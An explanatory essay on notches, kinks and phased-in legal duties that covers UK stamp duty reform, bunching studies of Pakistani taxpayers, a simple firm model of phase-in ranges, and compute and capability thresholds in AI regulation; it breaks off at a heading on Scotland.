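# Graduated obligations and cliff-edge thresholds: can phased duties reduce the incentive to stay just below the line?

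## Thresholds, cliff edges and graduated duties

A graduated obligation is a legal duty that grows with the size of the firm, purchase or product it covers, or that is phased in over several steps or a period of years. A cliff-edge duty applies in full as soon as a measured quantity passes a single line. Stamp duty land tax, the United Kingdom's tax on house purchases, had cliff edges until December 2014. Under the *Finance Act 2003*, the buyer paid a percentage of the whole price, which was 1% for a home that cost more than £125,000 and up to £250,000, then 3% up to £500,000. The tax on a £250,000 home was therefore £2,500, and one more pound on the price raised it to £7,500. This jump was large enough for Hilber and Lyytikäinen (2017), in *Transfer Taxes and Household Mobility*, to use it to study how the tax affects people's willingness to move house.

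The £250,000 figure is a *threshold*, a value of a measured quantity at which legal duties change. The price is the *trigger measure*, the quantity that officials compare with the threshold. Other laws use a firm's annual sales, its headcount, or the computation that went into an AI model.

### The shape of the burden

On a graph with the trigger measure along the bottom and the total burden, in money or effort, up the side, the line for the old stamp duty rises gently to £250,000, jumps by £5,000, and then rises again from the higher level. Economists call this kind of threshold a *notch*, or more commonly a cliff edge. At a *kink*, the line changes slope but does not jump, because only the burden on each further unit changes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a survey of research on both, describes a kink as a break in the slope of the choices open to someone and a notch as a break in their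 level.

The 2014 stamp duty reform is an example of a kink. According to *Stamp duty land tax* (2014), the government's note on the measure, each rate now applied only to the part of the price within its band. Buyers paid nothing on the first £125,000, 2% on the next £125,000, and 5% on the part between £250,000 and £925,000. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, described this in *The impact of the reforms to the taxation of property transactions* (2014) as a move from a "slab" system to a "slice" system.

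Under the old rules, the duty on a price P between £125,000 and £500,000 was 0.01 × P, plus a further 0.02 × P if P was above £250,000. The duty therefore jumped by £5,000 as the price passed £250,000. Under the 2014 rates, the duty on a price between £125,000 and £925,000 is 0.02 × (P − 125,000), plus a further 0.03 × (P − 250,000) if P is above £250,000. The slice has no cliff because this further term starts from zero and grows with the price.

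A lawmaker who wanted to keep the old 3% charge on more expensive homes could also have increased the duty gradually with price. Suppose the duty rose in a straight line from £2,500 at a price of £250,000 to £9,000 at £300,000, and followed the old schedule above that price. That £50,000 interval would be a *phase-in range*, the stretch of the trigger measure over which a burden (here the extra charge) rises from nothing to its full level. On the graph, a ramp replaces the cliff, with a kink at each end. The table gives the duty under each design, to the nearest pound.

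| Price | Old duty (notch) | 2014 duty (kink) | Imagined phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| £240,000 | £2,400 | £2,300 | £2,400 |
| £250,000 | £2,500 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| £250,001 | £7,500 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| £260,000 | £7,800 | £3,000 | £3,800 |
| £300,000 | £9,000 | £5,000 | £9,000 |

Phasing in a given burden reduces the incentive to stop exactly at the threshold, but it also discourages growth, though less strongly, throughout the phase-in range. Within that range, each additional pound on the house price adds 13 pence to the buyer's duty, compared with 3 pence above it. The shorter the range, the higher this marginal rate has to be.

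A *tier* is one of several bands, each with its own set of duties. Once an amendment passed in 2010 took effect, the old stamp duty on homes had five tiers, with rates from 0% to 5%. The tax rose with the price within each taxed tier and jumped at each boundary, creating a notch. Most income taxes also have tiers, but the higher rate usually applies only to income above each line, so the boundaries are kinks rather than notches. In *Buenas notches*, a study of lines in tax law, Slemrod (2013) reports from personal observation that at least half of undergraduates starting a public finance class mistake the kinks in the US income tax for notches, and that about a quarter still do when they finish it.

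Real schedules mix these shapes. The rate of the American credit for child and dependent care falls by one percentage point for every $2,000 of income above a threshold, so its phase-in range is made up of many small notches. In Germany, by contrast, the marginal tax rate in 2010 rose continuously from 14% to 24% between incomes of €8,004 and €13,469, so the graph of tax owed is a smooth curve over that range.

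Notches differ in what happens above the line. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied Pakistan's income tax, which had brackets like those of the old stamp duty. They distinguish a pure notch, which adds a fixed sum but leaves the marginal rate unchanged, from a proportional notch, which applies a higher rate to the whole amount, so the tax also rises faster above the line. Stamp duty had proportional notches. Regulation often creates something closer to a pure notch, because much of the cost of coming under the rules (hiring a compliance officer, learning the forms, setting up records) is about the same for a firm just over the line as for one far above it. This fixed part is the *entry cost* of a regime.

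*Bunching* is an excess of firms or people just below a threshold, compared with what one would expect without it. The *bunching range* is the range above the threshold from which they have moved down. A notch causes bunching only if people can choose which side of it they are on. Slemrod cites a Canadian welfare scheme that paid more to people over 30 than to people under 30, which could not cause bunching because people cannot choose their age.

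### How much, and what kind

Slemrod uses the term *quantity notch* for a threshold in the amount that a government taxes, such as a house price or an income. Jerusalem's property tax had one in 2010. In one zone, the annual rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. The higher rate applied to the whole floor area, so crossing 120 square metres raised the annual tax by about 1,682 shekels.

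Many legal lines sort things by kind instead. Slemrod calls these *characteristic notches*, and groups them by the questions a news reporter asks.

Tax treatment can depend on what is taxed, who is taxed, and where and when a transaction happens. Many American states tax restaurant meals and exempt groceries, so someone has to decide which category food from a supermarket salad bar belongs to. Married and single people face different tax schedules, and a small firm may qualify for simpler rules than a large one. A bottle of spirits is taxed differently in Massachusetts than a short drive away in New Hampshire. A gain that an investor realises on 31 December can be taxed at a different rate from one realised the next day.

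Characteristic notches, where the tax jumps when a product's features change its category, can lead firms to redesign products as well as hold back to stay below a line. After Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers brought out a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. In Chile, where panel trucks were not subject to the high tax on cars, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon went on sale. Few buyers would have wanted these vehicles if the tax had treated both categories alike. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015) calls this tax-driven product innovation and examines how lawmakers should take it into account when drawing lines.

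Most of the underlying characteristics are continuous. Latitude, the hour of a sale and the salt in a can of soup all vary by degrees, so in principle a duty could vary with them. Sometimes this would be easy. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars rises in steps averaging about $800 as a car's rating falls past set miles-per-gallon thresholds. It could have risen smoothly instead, because testers already measure fuel economy as a single number and the harm from burning petrol does not rise in steps.

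Other duties have no natural halfway form. American corporations with more than $10 million of assets must file Schedule M-3, a detailed reconciliation of the profit in their accounts with the profit they report for tax, and a firm either files it or does not. Likewise, a business is in either the ordinary value added tax system or the simplified one for small firms, and it is either a partnership or a corporation. Slemrod concludes that notches are inevitable for duties like these. He seems right that there must be a jump, but its size can change. An official could design a shorter form for mid-sized firms and so replace one large jump with two smaller ones. Removing the jump altogether would require a *scalable duty*, one whose amount can vary continuously, such as a fee, a number of audit hours or the size of a sample that inspectors check. Most regulatory regimes contain some duties of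 each sort, and the least divisible ones limit how smooth the whole regime can be.

### Three ways to end up below a line

If a house would have sold for £255,000 without the notch, the buyer and seller have more than £5,000 to gain by getting the price down to £250,000. They can do this in quite different ways.

People can stay below a threshold by changing what they buy or do. A buyer can choose a smaller house, or an owner can leave the kitchen unrenovated. Hilber and Lyytikäinen were concerned that some owners in their data who hoped to move might neglect renovation to keep their house's value below the cut-off. Economists call this a real response, meaning that people buy less housing, do less work or produce less than they otherwise would.

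People and firms can lawfully rearrange how a rule applies to them without changing the underlying facts. Slemrod repeats an anecdote from Jerusalem about people who buy two adjacent flats, each smaller than 120 square metres, and knock down the wall between them, so that the family lives in one large home but is taxed on two small ones. The *Finance Act 2003* blocks the equivalent move for stamp duty by adding together the prices of linked transactions before setting the rate. People and firms can also shift dates. When the top rate of US income tax rose between 1992 and 1993, Wall Street increased the share of bonuses it paid at the end of the year, rather than at the start of the next, from about a third to about two thirds.

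Or they can lie, by declaring a price of £250,000 and paying the remaining £5,000 in cash. Only this misreporting is evasion in the strict sense, but people in policy debates often use the word for all three responses, which confuses the choice of remedy. An audit can expose a false figure, and a better definition, like the one for linked transactions, can stop a rearrangement. Neither affects a firm that has actually stayed small, though that may not be a failure if the rule exists because large firms are more dangerous. Changing how the burden increases around the threshold weakens the motive for all three responses.

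The responses are hard to tell apart in data because each puts the firm or person in the same place on the graph. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income that Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages that others had reported for them, which are difficult to falsify, and concluded that about two thirds of the wage earners' response was real. This share may be too high, because the test would presumably count it as a real response if an employer agreed to delay part of a salary until the next tax year. They also studied a line of the "who" type. Pakistan taxed people more heavily if over half their income came from self-employment, and an excess of taxpayers reported a share just under half. Some may have taken on more waged work and others may only have relabelled their receipts, but a count of taxpayers near the line cannot separate the two groups.

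Slemrod has proposed a rough order in which people respond to taxes: they change the timing of transactions most readily, then their accounting and avoidance, and real behaviour such as work and saving least. Much evidence fits this order, though Slemrod says nobody has yet explained it satisfactorily. If it also holds for regulation, a new threshold should lead to many changes in timing, accounting and avoidance before it makes many firms smaller.

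### Compute and capability as trigger measures

Rules for AI developers set thresholds using company revenue and some less familiar measures. One is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOPS is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip or cluster performs per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two, but many texts do not. Legal thresholds are commonly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

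Lawmakers care about what a model can do and use training compute as a proxy for it. Under the EU's AI Act, the test for the strictest tier of general-purpose models is "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission's *Article 51* shows that training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the proxy's advantages: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. Compute also tends to rise with capability, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) points out. In Slemrod's terms, a compute threshold is a characteristic notch based on a single number, like a car's fuel economy, because it sorts models into categories rather than imposing a charge per operation.

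A developer near such a line can respond in all three ways. It can train a smaller model, move some of the computation into a stage that the rule does not count, or report a false total. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, addresses the second response by including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the count, much as the stamp duty law added up linked purchases.

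Training compute is nonetheless becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and of the computation a model uses while it answers, neither of which is included in a count of pre-training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

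An alternative to measuring compute is to measure a model's ability directly. A *capability score* is a model's result on a set of tests, or on an index that places many models on one scale, such as the index from the research group Epoch AI. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured or judged ability at which further safeguards or duties apply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define such levels in their own safety frameworks. Scores are closer than compute to what lawmakers want to measure, but a developer can get them only once there is a model to test.

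Measures of AI ability suit a single threshold better than a duty that rises with the score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal intervals, whereas each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. A single threshold doesn't need equal intervals, because the score only has to put models in the right order around the line. A duty that grew by a fixed amount with each point would need every point to represent the same increase in ability.

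## How a cliff edge rewards staying just below it

A notch can leave people with less money when they earn more. Suppose everyone pays 20% of their earnings in tax, and anyone who earns more than 100 owes a further 2. A person who earns 100 keeps 80, but a person who earns 101 pays 22.20 and keeps only 78.80. Take-home pay does not get back to 80 until earnings reach 102.5. Economists call the interval between 100 and 102.5 the *dominated range*, because someone in it could have more money for less work by earning 100.

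The width of the range is the jump divided by the share of each additional unit that the person keeps, here 2 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 2.5. For a proportional notch, that share is the one kept above the line. In Pakistan in the late 2000s, a self-employed person whose taxable income passed 500,000 rupees owed 12.5% of all of it instead of 10%, an extra 12,500 rupees. The dominated range was 12,500 ÷ 0.875, or about 14,286 rupees.

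People's attitudes to work and tax affect their choices only above this range. Someone who would have earned 104 without the notch can still do so and keep 81.20, but that is only 1.20 more than they would keep at 100, and it may not be worth the extra work. The bunching range is therefore usually wider than the dominated range. A kink has no dominated range unless the marginal rate above it exceeds 100%.

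This arithmetic covers a single year. A person near the top of the dominated range might sensibly accept the loss if higher earnings now lead to a better job later. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, shows that such career effects shrink the range but don't remove it, because the future gain from earning just above the line is too small to offset the jump in tax. The same should hold for a firm that needs to grow this year to win larger customers next year.

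### A firm near the line

A firm gives up profit by staying small. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. A rule applies above a certain size, and any firm that crosses that line pays a fixed cost F. Each firm has an ideal size, at which it would make the most profit without the rule. A firm whose ideal size is x above the line loses kx²/2 in profit by shrinking to the line, where k sets how quickly the loss grows.

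The loss depends on the square of x because a profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. Giving up the last bit of growth costs little profit, but each further cut costs more than the one before. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of approximation for taxpayers near their preferred income.

A firm shrinks if kx²/2 is less than F, or equivalently if x is less than w = √(2F/k). With F = 8 and k = 1, w is 4.

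| Ideal size above the line (x) | Profit lost by shrinking | Cost of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | Shrink |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8 | Shrink |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8 | Cross |

Suppose the ideal sizes are evenly spread, with one firm for each unit of size. The four firms that would have been up to 4 units above the line then gather at it, leaving a gap just above. Their combined loss is the area under kx²/2 between 0 and w, which is kw³/6, or 10.67. This loss grows in proportion to the number of firms per unit.

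On average, a firm that shrinks loses a third of F, whatever the values of F and k. Firms in the upper half of the bunching range, which shrink the furthest, bear seven eighths of the total loss. If a long enough slope replaced the jump, most of these firms would shrink a little instead of all the way to the line.

Raising F increases the total loss more than proportionally. If F rises from 8 to 32, w doubles to 8 and the loss grows eightfold to 85.33, because twice as many firms shrink and each loses four times as much on average. Lowering k also increases the total loss, even though each firm loses less from a given cut. With F at 8, reducing k from 1 to 0.25 doubles the total loss to 21.33 because twice as many firms find it worthwhile to shrink below the line.

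A low k could mean that firms can lower the trigger measure through paperwork, in which case part of the loss is lawyers' and accountants' fees. The total leaves out the compliance costs of firms that cross the threshold and what the rule was meant to achieve. If the rule requires safety records, for example, four firms that would have kept them now keep none.

### Finding the missing firms

Many French firms have 49 employees, one fewer than the number at which a set of labour duties begins. To measure the threshold's effect, researchers need to compare that count with how many firms would have 49 employees without it. They can't observe the second number, so they estimate it from the parts of the firm-size distribution that the threshold should not have affected.

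Kleven and Waseem developed a way to estimate how many taxpayers would be in each income band without a notch. They sort taxpayers into narrow bands, leave out the bands near the line on both sides, and fit a smooth curve to the counts in the rest. They then extend the curve across the gap to estimate the counts in the omitted bands. Bunching is the excess over the curve just below the line, and missing mass is the shortfall above the line.

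The researcher has to decide how wide the gap should be. Its lower end is easy to see on a graph because the spike below a notch is usually sharp. The upper end is harder to see because the shortfall above the notch fades out gradually. In the later version of the study, which forms a chapter of the thesis, Waseem finds the upper end by widening the gap until the number of people missing above the notch equals the excess below it, since the extra people below must have come from above.

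The size of the spike shows how far people moved. In the firm model, an excess of four firms where one per unit is normal means that w is 4. An analyst who knew that k is 1 could then calculate the crossing cost as kw²/2 = 8. Tax economists know the size of the jump, so they use the spike to estimate how sensitive incomes are to tax. Kleven notes that the approach began with taxes and has since spread to other fields.

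All of this assumes that the distribution would be smooth at that point without the line. In Pakistan it would not have been, because the notches were at round numbers and almost 60% of the self-employed reported their income in even thousands. There would have been some excess at 300,000 rupees under any tax schedule. Kleven and Waseem analysed the people who did not report in even thousands separately. For the full sample, they compared the spikes at notches with those at similar round numbers, such as 250,000, where the tax rate did not change.

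A 2008 tax reform in Pakistan provided a better check than any fitted curve. It let wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching and the missing mass at the old notches disappeared. A little bunching appeared at some of the new kinks, but it was not statistically significant.

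### Who moved in Pakistan

The thesis version covers all of the roughly 4 million personal income tax returns filed in Pakistan from 2006 to 2009. The self-employed faced 13 notches, and wage earners faced 20 under the schedule that applied until 2008. At every notch Waseem examined, there was a spike in the number of taxpayers just below it and fewer than expected just above.

At the four notches between 300,000 and 600,000 rupees, the excess of self-employed people below the line was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in one 500-rupee band, leaving out those who reported income in round thousands. The most responsive had cut their income by 35,000 to 40,000 rupees, or roughly a tenth, to get below the line. For wage earners, the excess was only 0.3 to 0.8 times the expected number. Their notches were smaller (at an income of 500,000 rupees, tax jumped by 5,000 rupees, compared with 12,500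 for the self-employed), and many had contracts that fixed their pay and hours.

Many people also stayed in the dominated range, where nobody should want to be. The table compares their number with the number expected there without the notch.

| Group | Notch (rupees) | Rise in tax rate on whole income | Width of dominated range (rupees) | Share who stayed in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 300,000 | 2.5 points | 8,108 | 68% |
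| Self-employed | 400,000 | 2.5 points | 11,111 | 71% |
| Self-employed | 500,000 | 2.5 points | 14,286 | 51% |
| Self-employed | 600,000 | 2.5 points | 17,647 | 86% |
| Wage earners | 400,000 | 1 point | 4,145 | 91% |
| Wage earners | 500,000 | 1 point | 5,236 | 89% |
| Wage earners | 700,000 | 1.5 points | 11,351 | 87% |

Economists use the word *frictions* for whatever keeps people from a choice that would leave them better off, such as a fixed contract, the trouble of rearranging their affairs or ignorance of the rule. The frictions here were large, since most of the self-employed people in these ranges passed up a gain worth about 2.5% of their gross income.

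Misunderstanding partly explains why some people were in dominated ranges, the incomes just above a notch where earning less would have left them with more after tax. Between about 15% and 30% of the self-employed people in these ranges had calculated a tax bill that did not match the income on their own return, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below a notch. People also seem to have learned. Among those who filed every year and did not report incomes in round thousands, the share in a dominated range fell from 4.3% in 2006 to 3.6% in 2009, while the share just below a notch rose from 25.2% to 32.0%. Learning may not account for the whole change, because four years is a short period and incomes were rising quickly with inflation while the notches did not change. Still, only about one in a thousand was in a dominated range in all four years.

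### What frictions hide

A small spike can occur even when the burden is heavy, because some firms cannot adjust. If half the firms in the model cannot adjust, the spike at the line is 2 firms instead of 4. An analyst who ignored frictions would then estimate w at 2 and the cost of crossing at 2, a quarter of the true cost. If nine in ten firms could not adjust, as with Pakistan's wage earners, the estimated cost would be 0.08, a hundredth of the true cost.

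Kleven and Waseem correct for this by dividing the bunching they observe by the share of people who responded. They calculate that without frictions, bunching would have been about ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. If frictions diminish as people learn a rule, a threshold's effect in its first few years will be smaller than its eventual effect.

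Frictions also change who bears the cost. A firm that would ideally be 1 unit above the line could avoid the rule by giving up 0.5 of profit. If it learns about the line too late, or not at all, it pays 8. The regulator may not mind, since the firm then has to comply, but the least attentive firms bear the heaviest burden.

Even after the correction, the Pakistani taxpayers were not very sensitive to tax rates. Most of Waseem's lower estimates for the self-employed imply that if people kept 10% more of each additional rupee, their incomes would rise by between 0.5% and 1.5%. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), argues that notches are inefficient mainly because they cause large responses even among people whom an ordinary tax rate would hardly affect. The firm model gives the same result. Because of its square root, firms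 that find it a hundred times as costly to shrink still have a bunching range a tenth as wide.

### When the best choice is not on offer

Anagol and colleagues give another reason why people end up just above a notch. Under the tax in the opening example, a freelancer might be able to earn 85 from existing clients or 101 by taking one more job. The job would raise take-home pay from 68 to 78.80, so it may well be worth taking. Earning exactly 100 would be better, but no client is offering a job of the right size. Firms that hire whole employees or bid for large contracts are in a similar position.

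Choices like these blur the spike. Some people end up well below the line and others just above it, because those were their nearest options. Anagol and colleagues call the average distance between options "lumpiness", and estimate it from how widely the bunching spreads.

If people are in the dominated range because their choices are lumpy, dividing by the share who responded is the wrong correction. It treats the others as having ignored the line, when they took it into account and chose their best available option. In simulations with lumpy choices, Anagol and colleagues found that this correction overstated people's sensitivity to tax.

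At kinks, the usual method errs in the opposite direction. Part of the blurred spike spills into the bands that researchers use to fit the expected curve, which raises the curve and makes the excess look smaller. In 1,000 simulated datasets with a true sensitivity of 0.3, the usual method's estimates averaged 0.243, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than a tenth of the time. The new method's estimates averaged 0.307. It was likely to do well because the simulated data followed its assumptions, but the usual method's error is still worrying.

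The shape of the data can help decide between the two accounts. A fixed cost of adjusting leaves a sharp spike at the line, while lumpy choices spread the spike out below it. Pakistan's spikes at income notches were very sharp, so Kleven and Waseem's correction is probably the better one there. Tax returns from small South African companies between 2014 and 2018 look lumpier. Anagol and colleagues estimate an average distance between options of 5,900 to 11,300 rand (about $410 to $785), depending on the kink. At all three kinks in the schedule, companies that paid a tax practitioner made less lumpy choices than those that did not. A large company whose lawyers are watching a threshold probably resembles the well-advised South African firms more than it does a Pakistani wage earner.

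At the lowest kink in the South African tax schedule, the marginal rate rose from 0% to 7% with no jump in the tax bill, yet companies behaved as though crossing it cost them about 340 rand ($24). They may have disliked the chore of making a payment, or they may have thought the new rate applied to all their income. In either case, a schedule with no cliff in law can still have one in practice. In a revised version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues also use the method to study the costs of complying with value added tax, which don't appear in tax returns.

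### Lines with too few firms

Measuring bunching requires many observations near the threshold. If an analyst expects 300 firms just below a line and finds 500, chance is almost never the explanation. If the analyst expects three and finds five, the proportions are the same, but chance would produce five or more nearly one time in five. Even with 4 million tax returns, Waseem left out the highest notches for wage earners because too few people had incomes near them.

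The difficulty of telling whether a developer is deliberately staying below a threshold is a serious problem for rules about AI. Only a few companies train models near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, each does few training runs of that size, and many do not publish their compute totals. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP may be avoiding a line at 10^26, or it may have run out of money, chips or useful data. A graph of all known models cannot distinguish between these explanations. Planning documents might, particularly if they show that the developer scaled back a run after lawmakers announced the threshold.

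Bunching is also harder to measure where thresholds are close together. Pakistan's lowest notches were so close that some people may have moved down past two at once, in which case the excess of taxpayers below a line would not match the shortfall above it. Where two rules begin at the same figure, the spike can reflect both. For example, wage earners with incomes below 500,000 rupees could often skip filing a return, although an earlier analysis found that this had little effect on the bunching there.

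Some people move well below a threshold instead of stopping just under it. In Pakistan, the tax rate jumped by about 6 percentage points on average when self-employment income passed 50% of a person's total income. The most responsive people cut their self-employment share by at least 37 percentage points, and some ended up well below half, so the extra taxpayers below the line were spread over a wide range.

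Firms that close or move abroad to avoid a rule do not add to the spike just below its threshold. A firm slightly above the threshold has little reason to leave because it can get below the line cheaply, but a firm far above it may decide that staying in the market is not worth the cost of the rule. These departures thin out the distribution everywhere above the bunching range, and the usual method treats the thinner distribution as normal. For a rule that covers a dozen companies, an analyst will learn more by estimating what crossing the threshold costs each company, and how easily each could change its trigger measure, than by looking for a spike.

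## Replacing the cliff with a slope

In the firm model above, a firm owes the whole cost F as soon as it crosses the line. If a lawmaker instead spreads F evenly over a phase-in range of width W, a firm pays nothing at the line, half of F midway through the range, and all of F from the end onwards. Within the range, each further unit of size costs the firm F/W.

### The same burden on a slope

A firm inside the range still gains by being a little smaller than its ideal size, because it saves F/W for each unit it gives up. Once it has shrunk by s, shrinking further costs it ks of profit per unit. It therefore stops when ks equals F/W, so s = F/(kW).

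If F = 8 and k = 1, as before, and the range W is 16, then s is 0.5. A firm whose ideal size is 5 units above the line chooses a size 4.5 units above it, gives up 0.125 of profit and pays 2.25.

Firms whose ideal size is less than s above the line stop at the line, since shrinking further would save them nothing. Only these firms bunch, and they number 0.5 on average instead of 4. All other firms in the range shrink by s. So do a few whose ideal size is just beyond the range, up to W + s/2 (here 16.25), because it is worth shrinking back into the range to pay slightly less than F.

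The total loss has two parts. The firms at the line lose ks³/6 between them, by the same sum as for the notch but with s in place of w. The other firms that shrink, W − s/2 in number, lose ks²/2 each. Together this makes ks²W/2 − ks³/12. Since w² = 2F/k, s can also be written as w²/(2W). Substituting this and dividing by the notch's total loss, kw³/6, gives:

loss on the slope ÷ loss at the notch = (3/4)(w/W) − (1/16)(w/W)³

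The formula holds when W is at least w/2. The table applies it to ranges of different widths, again with F = 8 and k = 1, so w is 4. As before, the losses exclude what firms pay towards F.

| Width of phase-in range (W) | Firms at the line | Firms that shrink | Largest loss for one firm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (notch) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7.33 |
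| 8 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3.92 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 16.25 | 0.125 | 1.99 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 32.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Phasing in duties replaces a large distortion for a few firms with a small one for many. This is worthwhile because the loss grows with the square of how much a firm shrinks, so sixteen small cuts cause much less loss than four large ones. Once the phase-in range is fairly long, doubling it roughly halves the total loss.

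Phasing in a heavy duty over a short range has practically the same effect as a cliff. If the phase-in range W is half the bunching range or less, exactly the same firms shrink to the line as under the notch.

Part of the gain comes from imposing a smaller burden. Firms with ideal sizes up to 16.25 above the line bear a total burden of 98 under the notch, but only 62 on the slope. The lawmaker could make up the difference by starting the range about 4.5 units below the old line. The loss would still be 1.99, but the rule would cover small firms that it used to exempt. Whether half the burden of a safety rule provides half the protection depends on how far its duties can be scaled.

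The spike at the line is a poor measure of the loss a slope causes. At W = 16, firms at the line bear only about 1% of the total loss, and firms spread thinly across the range bear the rest. Similarly, Alosa (2025) notes in the course slides *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects* that at a tax kink, people who would have earned more than the bunching range also cut their earnings. If the spike vanishes after a reform, firms no longer gather at the line, but they may still be slightly smaller than they would like.

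### Why a kink leaves no dominated range

In the earlier tax example, everyone paid 20% of their earnings and anyone who earned more than 100 owed a further 2. If the extra 2 built up evenly between 100 and 110, people would pay 0.20 in ordinary tax and 0.20 in the new charge on each unit earned in that range, and keep the other 0.60. Earning more would always leave them with more money, so nobody could come out ahead financially by staying below 100.

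If the charge is phased in too steeply, people can still lose money by earning more. If it built up between 100 and 102, the combined marginal rate would be 120%, and someone who earned 102 would take home 79.60, less than the 80 they would have kept at 100. The rate stays below 100% only if the phase-in range is wider than 2.5, the width of the notch's dominated range.

People who hardly respond to tax rates therefore behave very differently at the two kinds of threshold. In Kleven and Waseem's analysis, as sensitivity to tax rates falls to zero, the bunching range disappears at a kink but narrows only to the dominated range at a notch.

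Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, derived the size of the response to a kink. Let z be the income at the kink, t the marginal tax rate below it and Δt the increase in that rate. Let e be the elasticity, the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each additional unit. The width of the bunching range, Δz, is then given by:

Δz/z = e × Δt/(1 − t)

The number of people who bunch is Δz multiplied by the number who would otherwise have had each income near the kink. This version is for small changes in the rate. For a change of any size from t₁ to t₂, under Saez's simplifying assumption that e is constant and that being richer or poorer does not in itself change how much people work, the formula is:

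(z + Δz)/z = ((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₂))^e

If the rate rises from 20% to 30% at an income of 100 and e is 0.25, the first formula gives a bunching range of 3.1 and the second 3.4. The effect of a rate rise depends on the proportional fall in the share people keep, so a rise from 0% to 10% has the same effect as one from 90% to 91%.

People's response to a kink is proportional to their sensitivity, e, whereas their response to a notch falls much more slowly as e falls. Likewise, in the firm model, firms facing a slope shrink only a hundredth as much if shrinking is a hundred times as costly for them.

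Saez looked for bunching in samples of about 100,000 American tax returns a year from 1979 to 1994. He found clear bunching only at the first kink, where the marginal rate rose from zero to about 15%. The 1986 tax reform left one other large kink, from 15% to 28%, and he found no bunching there in the full sample even in 1994, though married people who itemised their deductions bunched a little. In the published version, Saez (2010) also found bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. He showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain this bunching.

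A missing hump could mean that people do not respond, or that they respond but cannot control their income precisely. Saez simulated the second possibility for people who earned around $40,000. The hump disappeared only if the elasticity e was below 0.2 or 0.3, or if their income varied by chance by more than about $5,000. Most people in the middle of the income range therefore seem to have responded weakly. A hump did appear at the point where tax starts, which is the same kind of kink that South African companies treated as though it were a notch.

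### Britain's overnight reform

The United Kingdom removed the notches from stamp duty in December 2014. In *Housing market responses to transaction taxes*, Best and Kleven (2018) found that the tax had greatly distorted the price, number and timing of UK property sales between 2004 and 2012. The OBR described "dead zones" just above the old thresholds, with very few sales. It expected the reform to fill these zones, but prices to keep clustering at round numbers, as they do where there is no threshold.

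The government announced the new rates without warning on 3 December and applied them from the next day. According to the *Stamp Duty Land Tax Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), ministers published no draft for consultation because they feared that buyers would rush or delay their purchases. The OBR noted that buyers who had exchanged contracts but not completed could use whichever system was cheaper for them.

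The government also changed the rates, charging 10% on the part of a price between £925,000 and £1.5 million and 12% on the part above that. Nearly all other buyers paid the same or less. *Preliminary Assessment of the 2014 Residential SDLT Slice Reforms* (2016), by the tax authority HMRC, estimated that the tax raised in the first year was £657 million less than the old rules would have raised on the same sales at the same prices. Removing a cliff without raising anyone's bill reduces revenue, because the new schedule has to start from the lower tax bill at each jump.

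Stamp duty on commercial property kept its notches until March 2016. In *Responsiveness of commercial transactions to Stamp Duty Land Tax*, Owen, Fradley and Claridge (2021) compared sales in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in the years before and after the notches were removed. The number of sales between £250,000 and £275,000, just above a point where the tax had jumped by £5,000, rose by 87%, from 857 to 1,606.

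A lower tax bill would have increased sales in this band anyway. The reform cut the tax in the middle of the band by 2% of the price, and Owen and colleagues estimate that a cut of that size increases commercial sales by about 23%. The end of the notch probably explains much of the rest, but a striking result in one band is limited evidence. At the other thresholds, they found no clear sign of bunching before the reform. Between £150,000 and £160,000, where the reform removed a smaller notch, recorded sales fell from 1,806 to 667.

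Exemptions can also bring cliffs back. *Stamp duty land tax*, a briefing by the TaxPayers' Alliance, a campaign group, describes a later relief that exempted first-time buyers from tax on the first £300,000 of a home's price but did not apply to homes above £500,000. At the briefing's rates, a first-time buyer paid £10,000 in tax on a £500,000 home and £15,000 on one that cost a pound more. This £5,000 jump was as large as the one at the same price under the old system.

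### Scotland's rush before April 2015

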